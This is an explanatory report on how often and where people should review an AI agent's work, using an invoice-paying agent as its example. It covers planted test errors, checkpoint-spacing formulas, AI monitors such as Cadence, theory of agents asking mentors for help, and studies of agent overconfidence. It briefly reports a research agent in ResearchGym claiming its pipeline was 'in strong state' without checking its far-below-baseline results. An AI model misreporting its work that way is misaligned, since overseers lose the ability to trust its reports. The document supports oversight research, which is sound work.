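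Reviewers should therefore get their evidence from sources other than the agent's own report. For a changed bank account, the clerk's screen could show the original invoice, the account in the company's files, the last few payments and the rule that applies. Before releasing the money, the clerk would call a number from those files, not from the invoice, and record who confirmed the change. Software might also help choose which decisions to show. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that linking an agent's decisions to source evidence helped AI monitors pick out the important decisions in most settings, but it did not measure whether people then caught more errors.

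### Planted test cases

The company can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting invoices with known serious errors among the real ones. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. If clerks catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If they catch eight of ten, the estimate is the same, but the interval widens to about 49% to 94%. A small department would need months to get a useful figure, and it also needs that figure to decide how far apart its fixed checkpoints should be.

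Planted cases may improve review as well as measure it, since they make errors less rare and give clerks feedback. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51.4% in the second round. Practice could explain some of the gain, because the study had no group that continued without feedback.

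The effect of a single warning may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a few planted cases each week would work better than a large exercise once a year.

The planted errors have to look like real ones. If every fake invoice comes from an unknown supplier, clerks will learn to spot the fakes and may still miss a changed account number on a familiar firm's invoice. The software must also keep planted invoices from reaching the bank, even if clerks approve them. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and only while planting continues, since errors become rare again once it stops.

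## How far apart should fixed checkpoints be?

If the company can estimate the cost of a clerk's time and of the errors that spread between checkpoints, a short formula gives the spacing with the lowest total cost. The formula works for errors that do more damage the longer they go uncorrected. Irreversible payments need a different calculation, and a few possible losses are too large for a comparison of average costs to be enough.

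### The basic interval

In the earlier example, an agent stores a wrong tax code and applies it to later invoices. Suppose a clerk examines the agent's stored settings and recent entries after every n tasks, at a cost of c per checkpoint. The agent makes lasting errors like this at a rate of p per task, and each further task it does before an error is corrected adds h to the damage.

Review then costs c/n per task. An error can begin anywhere between two checkpoints, so it stands for about n/2 tasks on average. The expected cost per task is

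c/n + phn/2.

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

n = √(2c/(ph)).

If a checkpoint costs $50 and each further task after a failure adds $100 of harm, the best spacing is about 18 tasks at a failure rate of 0.3%, the upper bound from the agent's clean record. If the company expands abroad and the agent meets more new types of task, the bound rises to 1.2% and the best spacing falls to about 9 tasks. The spacing is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a rate four times as high only halves it.

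Rough figures are enough for the company to choose a spacing. Checking every 18 tasks costs about $5.48 per task, half for review and half in harm from errors. Checking twice as often or half as often would raise the total by only 25%. A larger misestimate costs more. If the true failure rate is 0.03%, the best spacing is 58 tasks, and a company that still checks every 18 because it planned for the upper bound pays $3.05 per task instead of $1.73.

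The formula also assumes that a checkpoint takes the same amount of work however many tasks it covers. That is roughly true if the clerk looks only at the agent's current settings. If the clerk also reads every task since the last checkpoint, the reading adds a constant amount of work per task, which doesn't change the best spacing.

The formula gives the interval in tasks, not days. For an agent that handles 20 invoices a day, 18 tasks means roughly one checkpoint a day. If the volume grows to 200 a day, the agent gets through 18 tasks in under an hour, and the same daily check is about ten times too infrequent. The formula sets only the average spacing, so the company can still choose the exact times at random.

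### An older version of the formula

Computer operators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. When a long job crashed, they had to run it again from the start unless the machine had saved its state along the way. Each save took time, and without saves a crash wasted more work. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found that the best time between saves is approximately

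√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

In Young's example, saving the machine's state took 15 seconds and failures were 14.72 hours apart on average, so the machine should have saved about every 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used Young's result for fifty years.

The agent formula has the same form, with 1/p as the average number of tasks between failures and c/h as the cost of a review, measured in tasks' worth of harm. For the invoice agent these are 333 and 0.5, which again gives a review about every 18 tasks.

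However, Young assumed that operators notice a failure roughly when it happens. Unlike a crashed job, an agent with a wrong tax code keeps paying invoices. Young's checkpoints only limited how much work the machine had to repeat, but the company also uses its checkpoints to discover errors. The company's checkpoints therefore depend on the reviewer's catch rate, which Young's formula doesn't include.

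Young also treated failures as random, but admitted that in practice they cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Similarly, a clerk who has just corrected the agent's tax code has reason to check again soon, because the correction may not have worked.

### When reviewers miss errors

Let d be the catch rate, and suppose that each checkpoint gives a fresh and independent chance of catching an error. The error stands for n/2 tasks on average before the first checkpoint. The clerk then misses it an average of 1/d − 1 times before catching it, and each miss adds another n tasks. On average, the error stands for

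n(1/d − 1/2)

tasks, and the best spacing becomes

n = √(c/(ph(1/d − 1/2))).

With a perfect catch rate, this is the basic formula again. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Catch rate | Best spacing at a 0.3% failure rate | Best spacing at a 1.2% failure rate | Cost per task at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.3 tasks | 9.1 tasks | $5.48 |
| 80% | 14.9 tasks | 7.5 tasks | $6.71 |
| 50% | 10.5 tasks | 5.3 tasks | $9.49 |
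| 13.6% | 4.9 tasks | 2.5 tasks | $20.28 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Placing checkpoints closer together only partly makes up for a low catch rate. A company whose clerks catch 13.6% of errors pays nearly four times as much per task as one whose clerks catch them all, even when each uses its best spacing. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% would save more than $10 per task.

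The formula is unreliable if more frequent review makes the clerk less attentive. Suppose a clerk catches half of the errors when checking every 20 tasks, but gets bored and catches only a quarter when checking every 10. Errors then go uncaught for an average of 20 × 1.5 = 30 tasks under the first schedule and 10 × 3.5 = 35 under the second. The company would pay for twice as many reviews and find its errors later. Before scheduling more frequent reviews, it should use planted errors to test whether the clerk's catch rate falls.

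It also fails if a clerk who misses an error once will keep missing it. A clerk who doesn't know the right tax code for a Portuguese supplier won't recognise the wrong one at the next checkpoint either. In the extreme case, the clerk catches a share d of errors at the first opportunity and never catches the rest. More frequent review then helps only with the errors the clerk can recognise, so the best spacing is

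n = √(2c/(phd)).

At a catch rate of 50%, this gives about 26 tasks, compared with 10 or 11 if misses are independent. How often to review can therefore depend on why the clerk misses errors, even when the catch rate is the same.

The errors that the clerk can't recognise matter much more than the spacing. If they stand until an annual audit, 1,000 tasks later, each costs $100,000. At a failure rate of 0.3%, they add $150 per task, far more than the $5 or $10 in the table. The company should spend its money on a different kind of reviewer, such as a tax adviser who checks the stored codes once a quarter.

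A company can plant errors to test whether more frequent checkpoints would help. If a clerk misses one, the company can leave it in place for that clerk's next checkpoint, then show it to a second clerk. If both clerks keep missing the same errors, more frequent checkpoints will not help.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

Changing the time between checkpoints cannot recover money sent to a fraudster who has emptied the account, so the company needs to decide which payments to hold for prior approval.

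Holding a payment costs c. It prevents the loss only if the payment contains a serious error and the reviewer catches it, so approval is worthwhile when

p × d × loss > c.

Here the loss is whatever the company couldn't recover, which may be less than the full payment. Suppose a careful check costs $50, including a phone call to the supplier, and catches half of the serious errors. For familiar types of payment, where the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.34%, approval is worth its cost if the possible loss is above about $29,000. For first encounters, where the bound is 2.5%, the threshold is $4,000.

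With a single approval limit of $10,000, the software would hold many familiar payments that aren't worth a $50 check and release first payments of $4,000 to $10,000 that are worth one. Separate limits for familiar and first payments would fit the evidence better, and the software could easily apply them if it already counts task types.

A cheaper check can be worthwhile on smaller payments even if it catches fewer errors. Suppose a quick look at the screen costs $2 and catches 13.6% of errors. For first encounters, it is worthwhile on payments above about $590. Above about $5,300, the careful check is the better choice because its higher catch rate justifies the extra $48. The company could reasonably take a quick look at first payments between those amounts and check larger ones carefully.

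These limits are cautious because they use upper bounds on the failure rate. If the agent's true failure rate on familiar payments is a tenth of the bound, the $29,000 limit should be about $290,000. The calculation also leaves out good payments that the reviewer wrongly stops, and including them would raise the limits.

### Losses too large to average

A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5 million has an expected cost of $500. A company that handles many such risks can treat that as an ordinary expense. But the loss would bankrupt a company with $2 million in reserves, leaving it no later years in which to earn the money back.

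For risks like this, the company should decide what chance of ruin it can accept in a year. Suppose it makes 50 payments a year, each big enough to bankrupt it if sent to the wrong account. At the 0.34% bound, the chance of at least one such error is about 16%. A reviewer who catches half of these errors reduces the chance to 8%, and a second reviewer who catches half of what the first one misses reduces it to 4%. To reduce it to 1%, the reviewers together would have to catch about 94% of the errors, far above the catch rates in most of the studies of agents.

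The true failure rate is probably much lower than the bound, but the company can't confirm that from the record. Very large payments are also rare, so the agent will have made few of them. The company would do better to make the loss impossible, for example by having the bank refuse large transfers to any account that a person hasn't registered in advance. Reviews would then only need to cover the remaining risks.

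Zhou and colleagues reach a similar view. Their method places checkpoints to save the most time, but they suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions in future versions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Checkpoints within one long task

The basic formula applies to a stream of separate tasks, but Zhou and colleagues built their model for long tasks whose steps depend on one another, such as reconciling a year of supplier accounts.

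Zhou and colleagues based it on how the eight people in their first study dealt with errors. The participants first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They corrected that step by telling the agent what to change, and the agent redid the work from there. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo cycle.

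The model finds the schedule that makes the expected total time as short as possible. It uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem backwards from its end. The last step always has a check. For each earlier step, the program assumes that the user has just verified it and compares every possible position for the next check. The expected time for each position is the sum of

- the time to confirm the result at that position
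- the best expected time from there to the end, multiplied by the chance that all the steps since the last check are right
- for each step that could be the first wrong one, the chance of that multiplied by the time to find the error, redo the work and finish the task.

In the worked example, a task has five steps with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. After the user verifies step 1, the schedule has further checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. It skips a check after step 4 because the final check comes only one step later. For steps 4 and 5, a single check at the end takes an expected 2.4 units, while checking after each step takes about 3.

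The steps can have different success probabilities. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues gave four steps in the middle a success probability of 75% and the others 90% or 95%. The schedule put more checks among those four steps. If the company knew that part of a reconciliation involved an unfamiliar currency, it could concentrate its checks there.

The number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. In another 16-step simulation, the schedule had a check after almost every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, only the final check remained. The task still has a 15% chance of containing an error at that rate, but occasionally redoing the work takes less time than stopping to check along the way. This schedule is sensible if an error only wastes time. If the agent pays the wrong account at step 3, a check after step 16 comes too late to stop the payment.

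The test with 48 people used simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Checks during the task reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, the 13.54% saving mentioned earlier. The saving was about 29% when the error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks made the task take 4.5% longer, because the user had already stopped for checks that found nothing.

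Every run in this comparison contained an error, so the 13.54% is the saving when something has gone wrong. Participants also did one run without an error, but only so that they wouldn't expect one each time. For an agent that rarely makes mistakes, most checks would only add time, as the model predicts when the agent's accuracy is high.

The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one, but participants in the earlier study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. The program needs each step's success probability before the agent starts. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating this from benchmark results and updating the estimate as the agent succeeds or fails, but the initial estimate is mostly a guess for a step the agent has never tried.

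The exact placement of checks may not matter much, at least when the steps are alike. Zhou and colleagues also simulated random schedules that gave every step the same chance of a check. The best of these took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule and used about the same number of checks, so most of the benefit came from choosing roughly the right number.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

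Evenly spaced checkpoints make sense if an agent is equally likely to fail at every stage of a task. If it fails mostly near the start, checkpoints should come early. If its mistakes build up and confuse it later, checkpoints should get closer together towards the end.

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long the tasks take people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's results well: each agent seemed to have a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need. Under this rule, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth on three-hour tasks.

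Under this rule, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as tasks it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Agents therefore did worse on short tasks than they would have at a constant rate, though Ord considered the gap for the best model to be within the margin of error.

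In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis of METR's data, in which every model's failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on. The analysis used a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate at time t is proportional to t^(k − 1). The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. For AI agents, k was about 0.6, so the failure rate after 100 minutes is about 40% of the rate after 10 minutes. By the basic formula, checkpoints should therefore be about 1.6 times as far apart after 100 minutes as after 10.

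This could be a mistake, because a falling average doesn't show that any single task gets safer. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average starts at 5.5%. After 20 minutes, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the ones still going are mainly easy. Their average failure rate is about 2.2%, even though no task's rate has changed. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

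Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, because the same curve is consistent with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task. To tell them apart, Zhao used METR's repeated runs of agents on the same task. If a task's failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at it twice as to succeed once at a similar task of double the length. If the rate rises, the agent is less likely to succeed at the longer task.

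With this test, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the results suggested a rising rate. Results from the newer release were less clear. They suggested a rise for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way, but for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

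These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, mainly that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. If long tasks are harder for agents from the first minute, a rising failure rate in the calculation doesn't show when an agent goes wrong. Zhao suggests checking this by testing agents on shortened versions of the same task.

Until someone does that, early success in a long task gives the company no good reason to relax its checks later. Even spacing is a reasonable default, and a wrong assumption about the failure rate has a limited effect. The best interval varies inversely with the square root of that rate, so if the rate doubled halfway through, the best interval would shorten by only about 30%.

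### Different runs need different intervals

An experiment with coding agents shows how much the best interval can vary between runs by the same agent. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 300 real software problems and had a monitor inspect its progress at fixed intervals and offer advice. The monitor was another AI model, GPT-5.2, so the results concern the timing of checks, not how well people would perform them.

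The best interval between checks depended on whether the agent could solve a problem without a monitor. In a first run without one, the agent solved 145 problems and failed 155. When a monitor checked every 3 steps, the agent solved 23.9% of the problems it had failed, compared with 14.2% with checks every 15 steps. On the problems it had already solved, the agent succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval tested, and checking less often cut the amount of text the models processed by about a third.

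The company can't sort its tasks this way, because it learns which ones needed help only after they have gone wrong. Wang and colleagues' system, Cadence, adjusts the interval during the run. The first inspection comes after 5 steps. If the monitor finds no serious problem, the interval grows by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the monitor finds one, Cadence discards the agent's next step, has the agent try again, and resets the interval to 5.

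With one simple coding agent, Cadence raised the share of problems solved from 17.0% to 42.3%. Most of this gain didn't come from adjusting the interval. When Wang and colleagues let the monitor discard bad steps at fixed intervals, checking every 3 or 5 steps did about as well as Cadence, but checking every 7 steps did clearly worse.

| Schedule | Problems solved | Inspections per problem |
|---|---|---|
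| Cadence's adjustable interval | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |

The advantage of the fixed 3-step interval over Cadence could be due to chance. Cadence's adjustable interval achieved about the same success with 27% fewer inspections than checking every 5 steps and less than half as many as checking every 3. This would matter more with human reviewers, whose time is expensive, than with an AI monitor. But the system relied on the monitor to notice when a run was going badly. If a reviewer missed most problems, the interval would keep growing while the agent made mistakes.

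The benefit was also smaller for a better agent, partly because it finished in fewer steps, which left the monitor less chance to help. That agent solved 48.3% of the problems alone and 53.0% with Cadence.

A second coding agent often bundled several actions into one step. Of the 284 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed across both agents, 23 ended before the first inspection, all of them involving this second agent. The researchers suggest counting actions as well as steps. An invoice agent that pays 50 suppliers in each task raises the same problem, since 900 payments could go out between checkpoints set 18 tasks apart.

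### What does a review cost?

The calculations so far have used an invented cost of $50 per checkpoint. Measured review times imply a much lower cost, but they come from short laboratory tasks. In the 48-person study, participants spent an average of 32 seconds per run confirming results and 22 seconds finding errors. Each confirmation took 38% less time when checks came during the task, because the user had to consider only the latest steps. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 to 33 seconds to decide on a request, depending on how much evidence they saw.

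If a clerk costs $40 an hour, 33 seconds of work costs about 37 cents and 75 minutes costs $50. The two figures cover different kinds of work. Deciding whether a request looks acceptable takes seconds, while tracing a bank account, checking the stored tax codes and phoning a supplier can easily take an hour. The laboratory figures also leave out the time the clerk needs to return to other work and the cost of delayed payments.

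An error in this estimate has a limited effect on the spacing. A checkpoint that costs $12.50 instead of $50 should come every 9 tasks, and one that costs $200 should come every 37 tasks. The company could get a good enough estimate by having clerks record their time for a month, including telephone calls, and adding any late fees that the reviews caused.

The cost of review also determines whether spaced checkpoints are worth using. If each review takes six minutes, reviewing every task costs $4 per task. At a failure rate of 0.3%, checkpoints with the best spacing cost $5.48 per task, including the harm from errors that go uncorrected between them. If both kinds of review caught every error, reviewing every task would be cheaper. Checkpoints are cheaper only when the failure rate is below 0.16%, and the agent would have to complete about 1,900 tasks without a serious failure to establish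 that.

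## Can the agent or a detector tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

Agents and detectors can sometimes tell when a situation is unfamiliar, but not reliably enough for triggered checkpoints to replace fixed ones. In theory, an agent that asks for help whenever a case is unlike those people have already reviewed can become almost as safe as its reviewer while asking less and less often. In tests, though, agents often fail to ask when they should, and they are about as confident when they fail as when they succeed.

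### Asking when no reviewed case is close

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't learn by trial and error because one mistake may be irreparable. In each round, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all rounds. The agent never observes the chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

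The agent starts with a set of candidate policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every case, and gives each one a weight. In a random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and searches its stored cases for one in which the mentor chose the action that policy proposes. If no such case is within a set distance of the current one, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.

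Suppose the company describes each invoice by its amount and the percentage of tax withheld, and counts a difference of $1,000 or 5 percentage points as one unit of distance. It has stored three past cases. A clerk paid two invoices, for $2,000 and $6,000 with no tax withheld, and held one for $5,000 with 15% withheld. The threshold is 1.5 units, and the agent proposes to pay each of these new invoices.

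| New invoice | Distance to the nearest invoice the clerk paid | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500, no tax withheld | 0.5 | Pays |
| $5,000, 10% withheld | 2.2 | Asks |
| $20,000, no tax withheld | 14 | Asks |
| $6,000, no tax withheld, new bank account | 0 | Pays |

The $5,000 invoice is only one unit from a stored case, but the clerk held the invoice in that case, so it doesn't support paying this one. The last invoice may be fraudulent, but the agent pays it because the description doesn't include the bank account. If the company adds a feature that increases the distance by 10 units whenever the account differs from the one on file, the agent asks instead. The rule can detect only the kinds of unfamiliarity that the chosen features capture.

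### What the guarantee requires

In the main theorem, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls toward zero. The random questions limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance rule limits the harm when it does. If each unit of distance can add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, a mistake within 1.5 units adds at most 0.15 points. A hundred such mistakes could still add up to about a 14% chance of catastrophe, so longer runs need a smaller distance threshold.

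The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor is nearly always safe. The agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor, so a careless mentor makes the guarantee worthless.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy and would always handle the same case in the same way.
- An action the mentor chose in one case is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar case.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. If the set meets only the weaker of two standards of simplicity, the cases must also be fairly spread out, so that an adversary can't pick each one exactly.
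- The agent can measure how far a new case is from the stored ones.

A clerk who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would not meet the first condition. A change in tax law violates the second condition, because an invoice identical to last year's, and so at zero distance from it, may now need different handling.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that the guarantee is impossible without some limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy. They divide the possible cases into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one region doesn't help in another. An agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds never asks about most regions and has to guess there. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. An accounts department would have this problem if every supplier had its own arbitrary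 payment rule.

Even when all the conditions hold, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls slowly as runs get longer. With two features and the main theorem's settings, the agent asks at random in about 50% of rounds over a run of 1,000, and in 25% over a run of a million. With ten features, the figures are 85% and 72%. These percentages exclude the questions it asks about unfamiliar cases.

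### Actions that change what comes next

An agent that refused every payment would never send money to a fraudster, but it would be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to an agent that also has to earn reward. Each action affects which situation the agent faces next, and nobody resets it after a mistake. An untried action might lead to permanently high or permanently low reward, and the agent can't find out which without trying it. Instead of taking that risk, it can ask a mentor which action to take.

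They prove that any agent which meets the earlier safety standard under these assumptions will also come close to the mentor's reward. The agent loses reward mainly by ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. The safety gap limits how likely this is, and the agent then loses at most one unit of reward per remaining step. Over T steps, the expected shortfall is therefore at most (T + 1) times the safety gap. With a gap of 1% over 1,000 steps, the agent would lose at most about 10 units on average, out of a possible 1,000.

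The similarity assumption is still needed. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of distance. Similarly, if a tax rule started at $10,000, the dollar amount alone would be a misleading measure of the distance between invoices for $9,990 and $10,010.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and building such a detector is still a major open problem. They expect that starting from existing records would considerably reduce the number of questions. The invoice agent's reviewed tasks could provide such records if the reviewers' decisions were sound.

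### Deferring because the worst case looks bad

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of distance. It weights many possible models of the world by its prior beliefs and its experience. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the worst expected result under any of these models.

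The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and using them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

For example, the agent might have three explanations for a new bank account. It assigns a 90% probability to the supplier having changed banks, 7% to a typing error that will make the payment bounce, and 3% to fraud. At 95% pessimism, it ignores fraud because the first two explanations add up to 97%. At 98%, it has to include fraud, and paying then looks bad enough that it holds the payment or defers.

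The main safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have never happened. For any given event in this class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if its designers never thought of it. This is because one of the agent's models matches the real world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Experience before the event can't distinguish this model from the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent never drops it.

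If the agent initially gives the model a probability of 0.1%, it needs pessimism of 99.999% to keep its chance of causing the event below 1%. At 95% pessimism, the theorem gives no assurance about that event. The same caution applies to harmless events, so the agent might also leave its first payment in a new currency to the mentor.

Like the agent that uses distances, this one eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. But one of its models has to describe the true world, and the calculation is feasible only when the set of models is very simple. A company could still use the idea by having the agent list the plausible explanations for an odd invoice and check whether any of them would make payment a disaster.

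### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction takes much less computation. It uses past cases with known answers to decide when an agent should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies it to language models that plan a robot's actions.

Suppose the invoice agent gives a probability to each way of handling an invoice. The company takes 99 reviewed invoices and notes the probability the agent gave to the correct handling of each. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 95th as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 20%, the agent lists every option it gives a probability of at least 20%. It goes ahead if the list has exactly one option, and otherwise it asks. It would handle an invoice alone if it gave 97% to paying in full, but would ask if it gave 70% to paying in full and 25% to withholding tax.

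The correct option will be on the list at least 95% of the time if the new invoice and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new invoice is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in at least 95 of them the correct option is on the list. The agent therefore acts wrongly without asking on at most 5% of tasks. An overconfident agent may have to ask more often, but the 5% limit still holds because the cut-off comes from the agent's actual results.

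However, the 5% is an average over the whole task mix. By the earlier Good-Turing estimate, about 4% of the agent's tasks are of new types. Suppose it acts wrongly without asking on 1% of familiar tasks and on every new one. The overall rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 100% ≈ 5.0%,

which still satisfies the guarantee. If the company expands abroad and new types rise to 40% of tasks, the rate becomes 40.6%. The new tasks are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the 5% limit no longer applies, and nothing in the calculation would alert the company.

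The company could set a separate cut-off for first encounters. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 past cases and a 99% guarantee requires 99, so the agent's 120 first encounters are enough for either. But the guarantee holds only if future first encounters are exchangeable with earlier ones, and the types of situation the agent has yet to meet are probably rarer and odder.

The theorems about mentors require a sound measure of distance and a mentor whose answers don't change, but they don't require this condition. The version with the strictest standard of simplicity holds even when an adversary chooses each new case.

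### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Current agents ask for clarification more often when their work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns against overstating it. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and they came from one product used mostly for programming.

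Complexity isn't the same as unfamiliarity either. A long reconciliation of familiar accounts is more complex than a one-line invoice with a new bank account, but the invoice is less familiar. In a sample of the occasions when Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. These figures don't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

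Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured that directly. They took 300 programming and database tasks and built three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two conflicting instructions. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask an AI that stood in for a person, which answered only questions about a real gap. The table gives the results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each task.

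| Model | Gaps the agent asked about | Tasks passed when it had to ask | Tasks passed with all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. Only 26% to 57% of the questions addressed a real gap, depending on the model and the type of task.

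Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass without asking, which partly explains the drop in tasks passed. The share of gaps that agents asked about is better evidence of their judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since this test, and those may ask better questions. Training can also help. A smaller model that the researchers trained to ask well improved at both asking and passing tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

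Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. A company that reviews an agent's instructions before the agent starts will therefore miss many of the questions that come up later.

In ordinary use, agents rarely ask for clarification. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, they did so in roughly 3% of turns, while users pushed back against their work in nearly half. Some of those users had probably changed their minds, so not every objection means the agent should have asked a question.

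### How well agents predict their own success

A detector could use the agent's confidence instead of waiting for the agent to ask for help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model examined the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

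| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | How often a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column compares the estimates for a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, so uninformative estimates would score 50%. For a trigger, this column matters more than the high averages. A company can adjust the estimates of an agent that is always too confident, but that doesn't help if the estimates hardly differ between successes and failures. Suppose an agent fails 65% of its tasks, and its confidence is unrelated to which ones. To keep unreviewed failures down to 5% of all tasks, it would have to ask a human about roughly 92% of its tasks.

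Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 62%, 53% and 64%, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model first gave a 45% chance of success because it couldn't confirm a technical name the task depended on. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

Falling confidence during a task wasn't a useful warning either. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, so an alarm based on a drop would have gone off in nearly all of them. The average drop was also slightly larger in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

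Instructions to look for bugs helped somewhat, lowering the share of failures that received an estimate of 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. Claude's and Gemini's estimates also seemed to separate successes from failures better, but GPT's only became lower for successes and failures alike.

These tasks were hard for all three models, and the same estimates might be about right for routine work. But unfamiliar tasks are often hard, and those are the tasks for which the company needs a warning. In one run described in *ResearchGym* (2026), a research agent showed an extreme form of the same problem. It wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had made such claims after changing code or starting a job, without checking the results.

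The model's internal activity may be a better guide than what it writes. In tests on three fairly small open models, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, 2026) predicted success more accurately from this activity than from measures based on the model's output. But a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't see this activity, and a predictor trained on past tasks may be unreliable on tasks unlike them.

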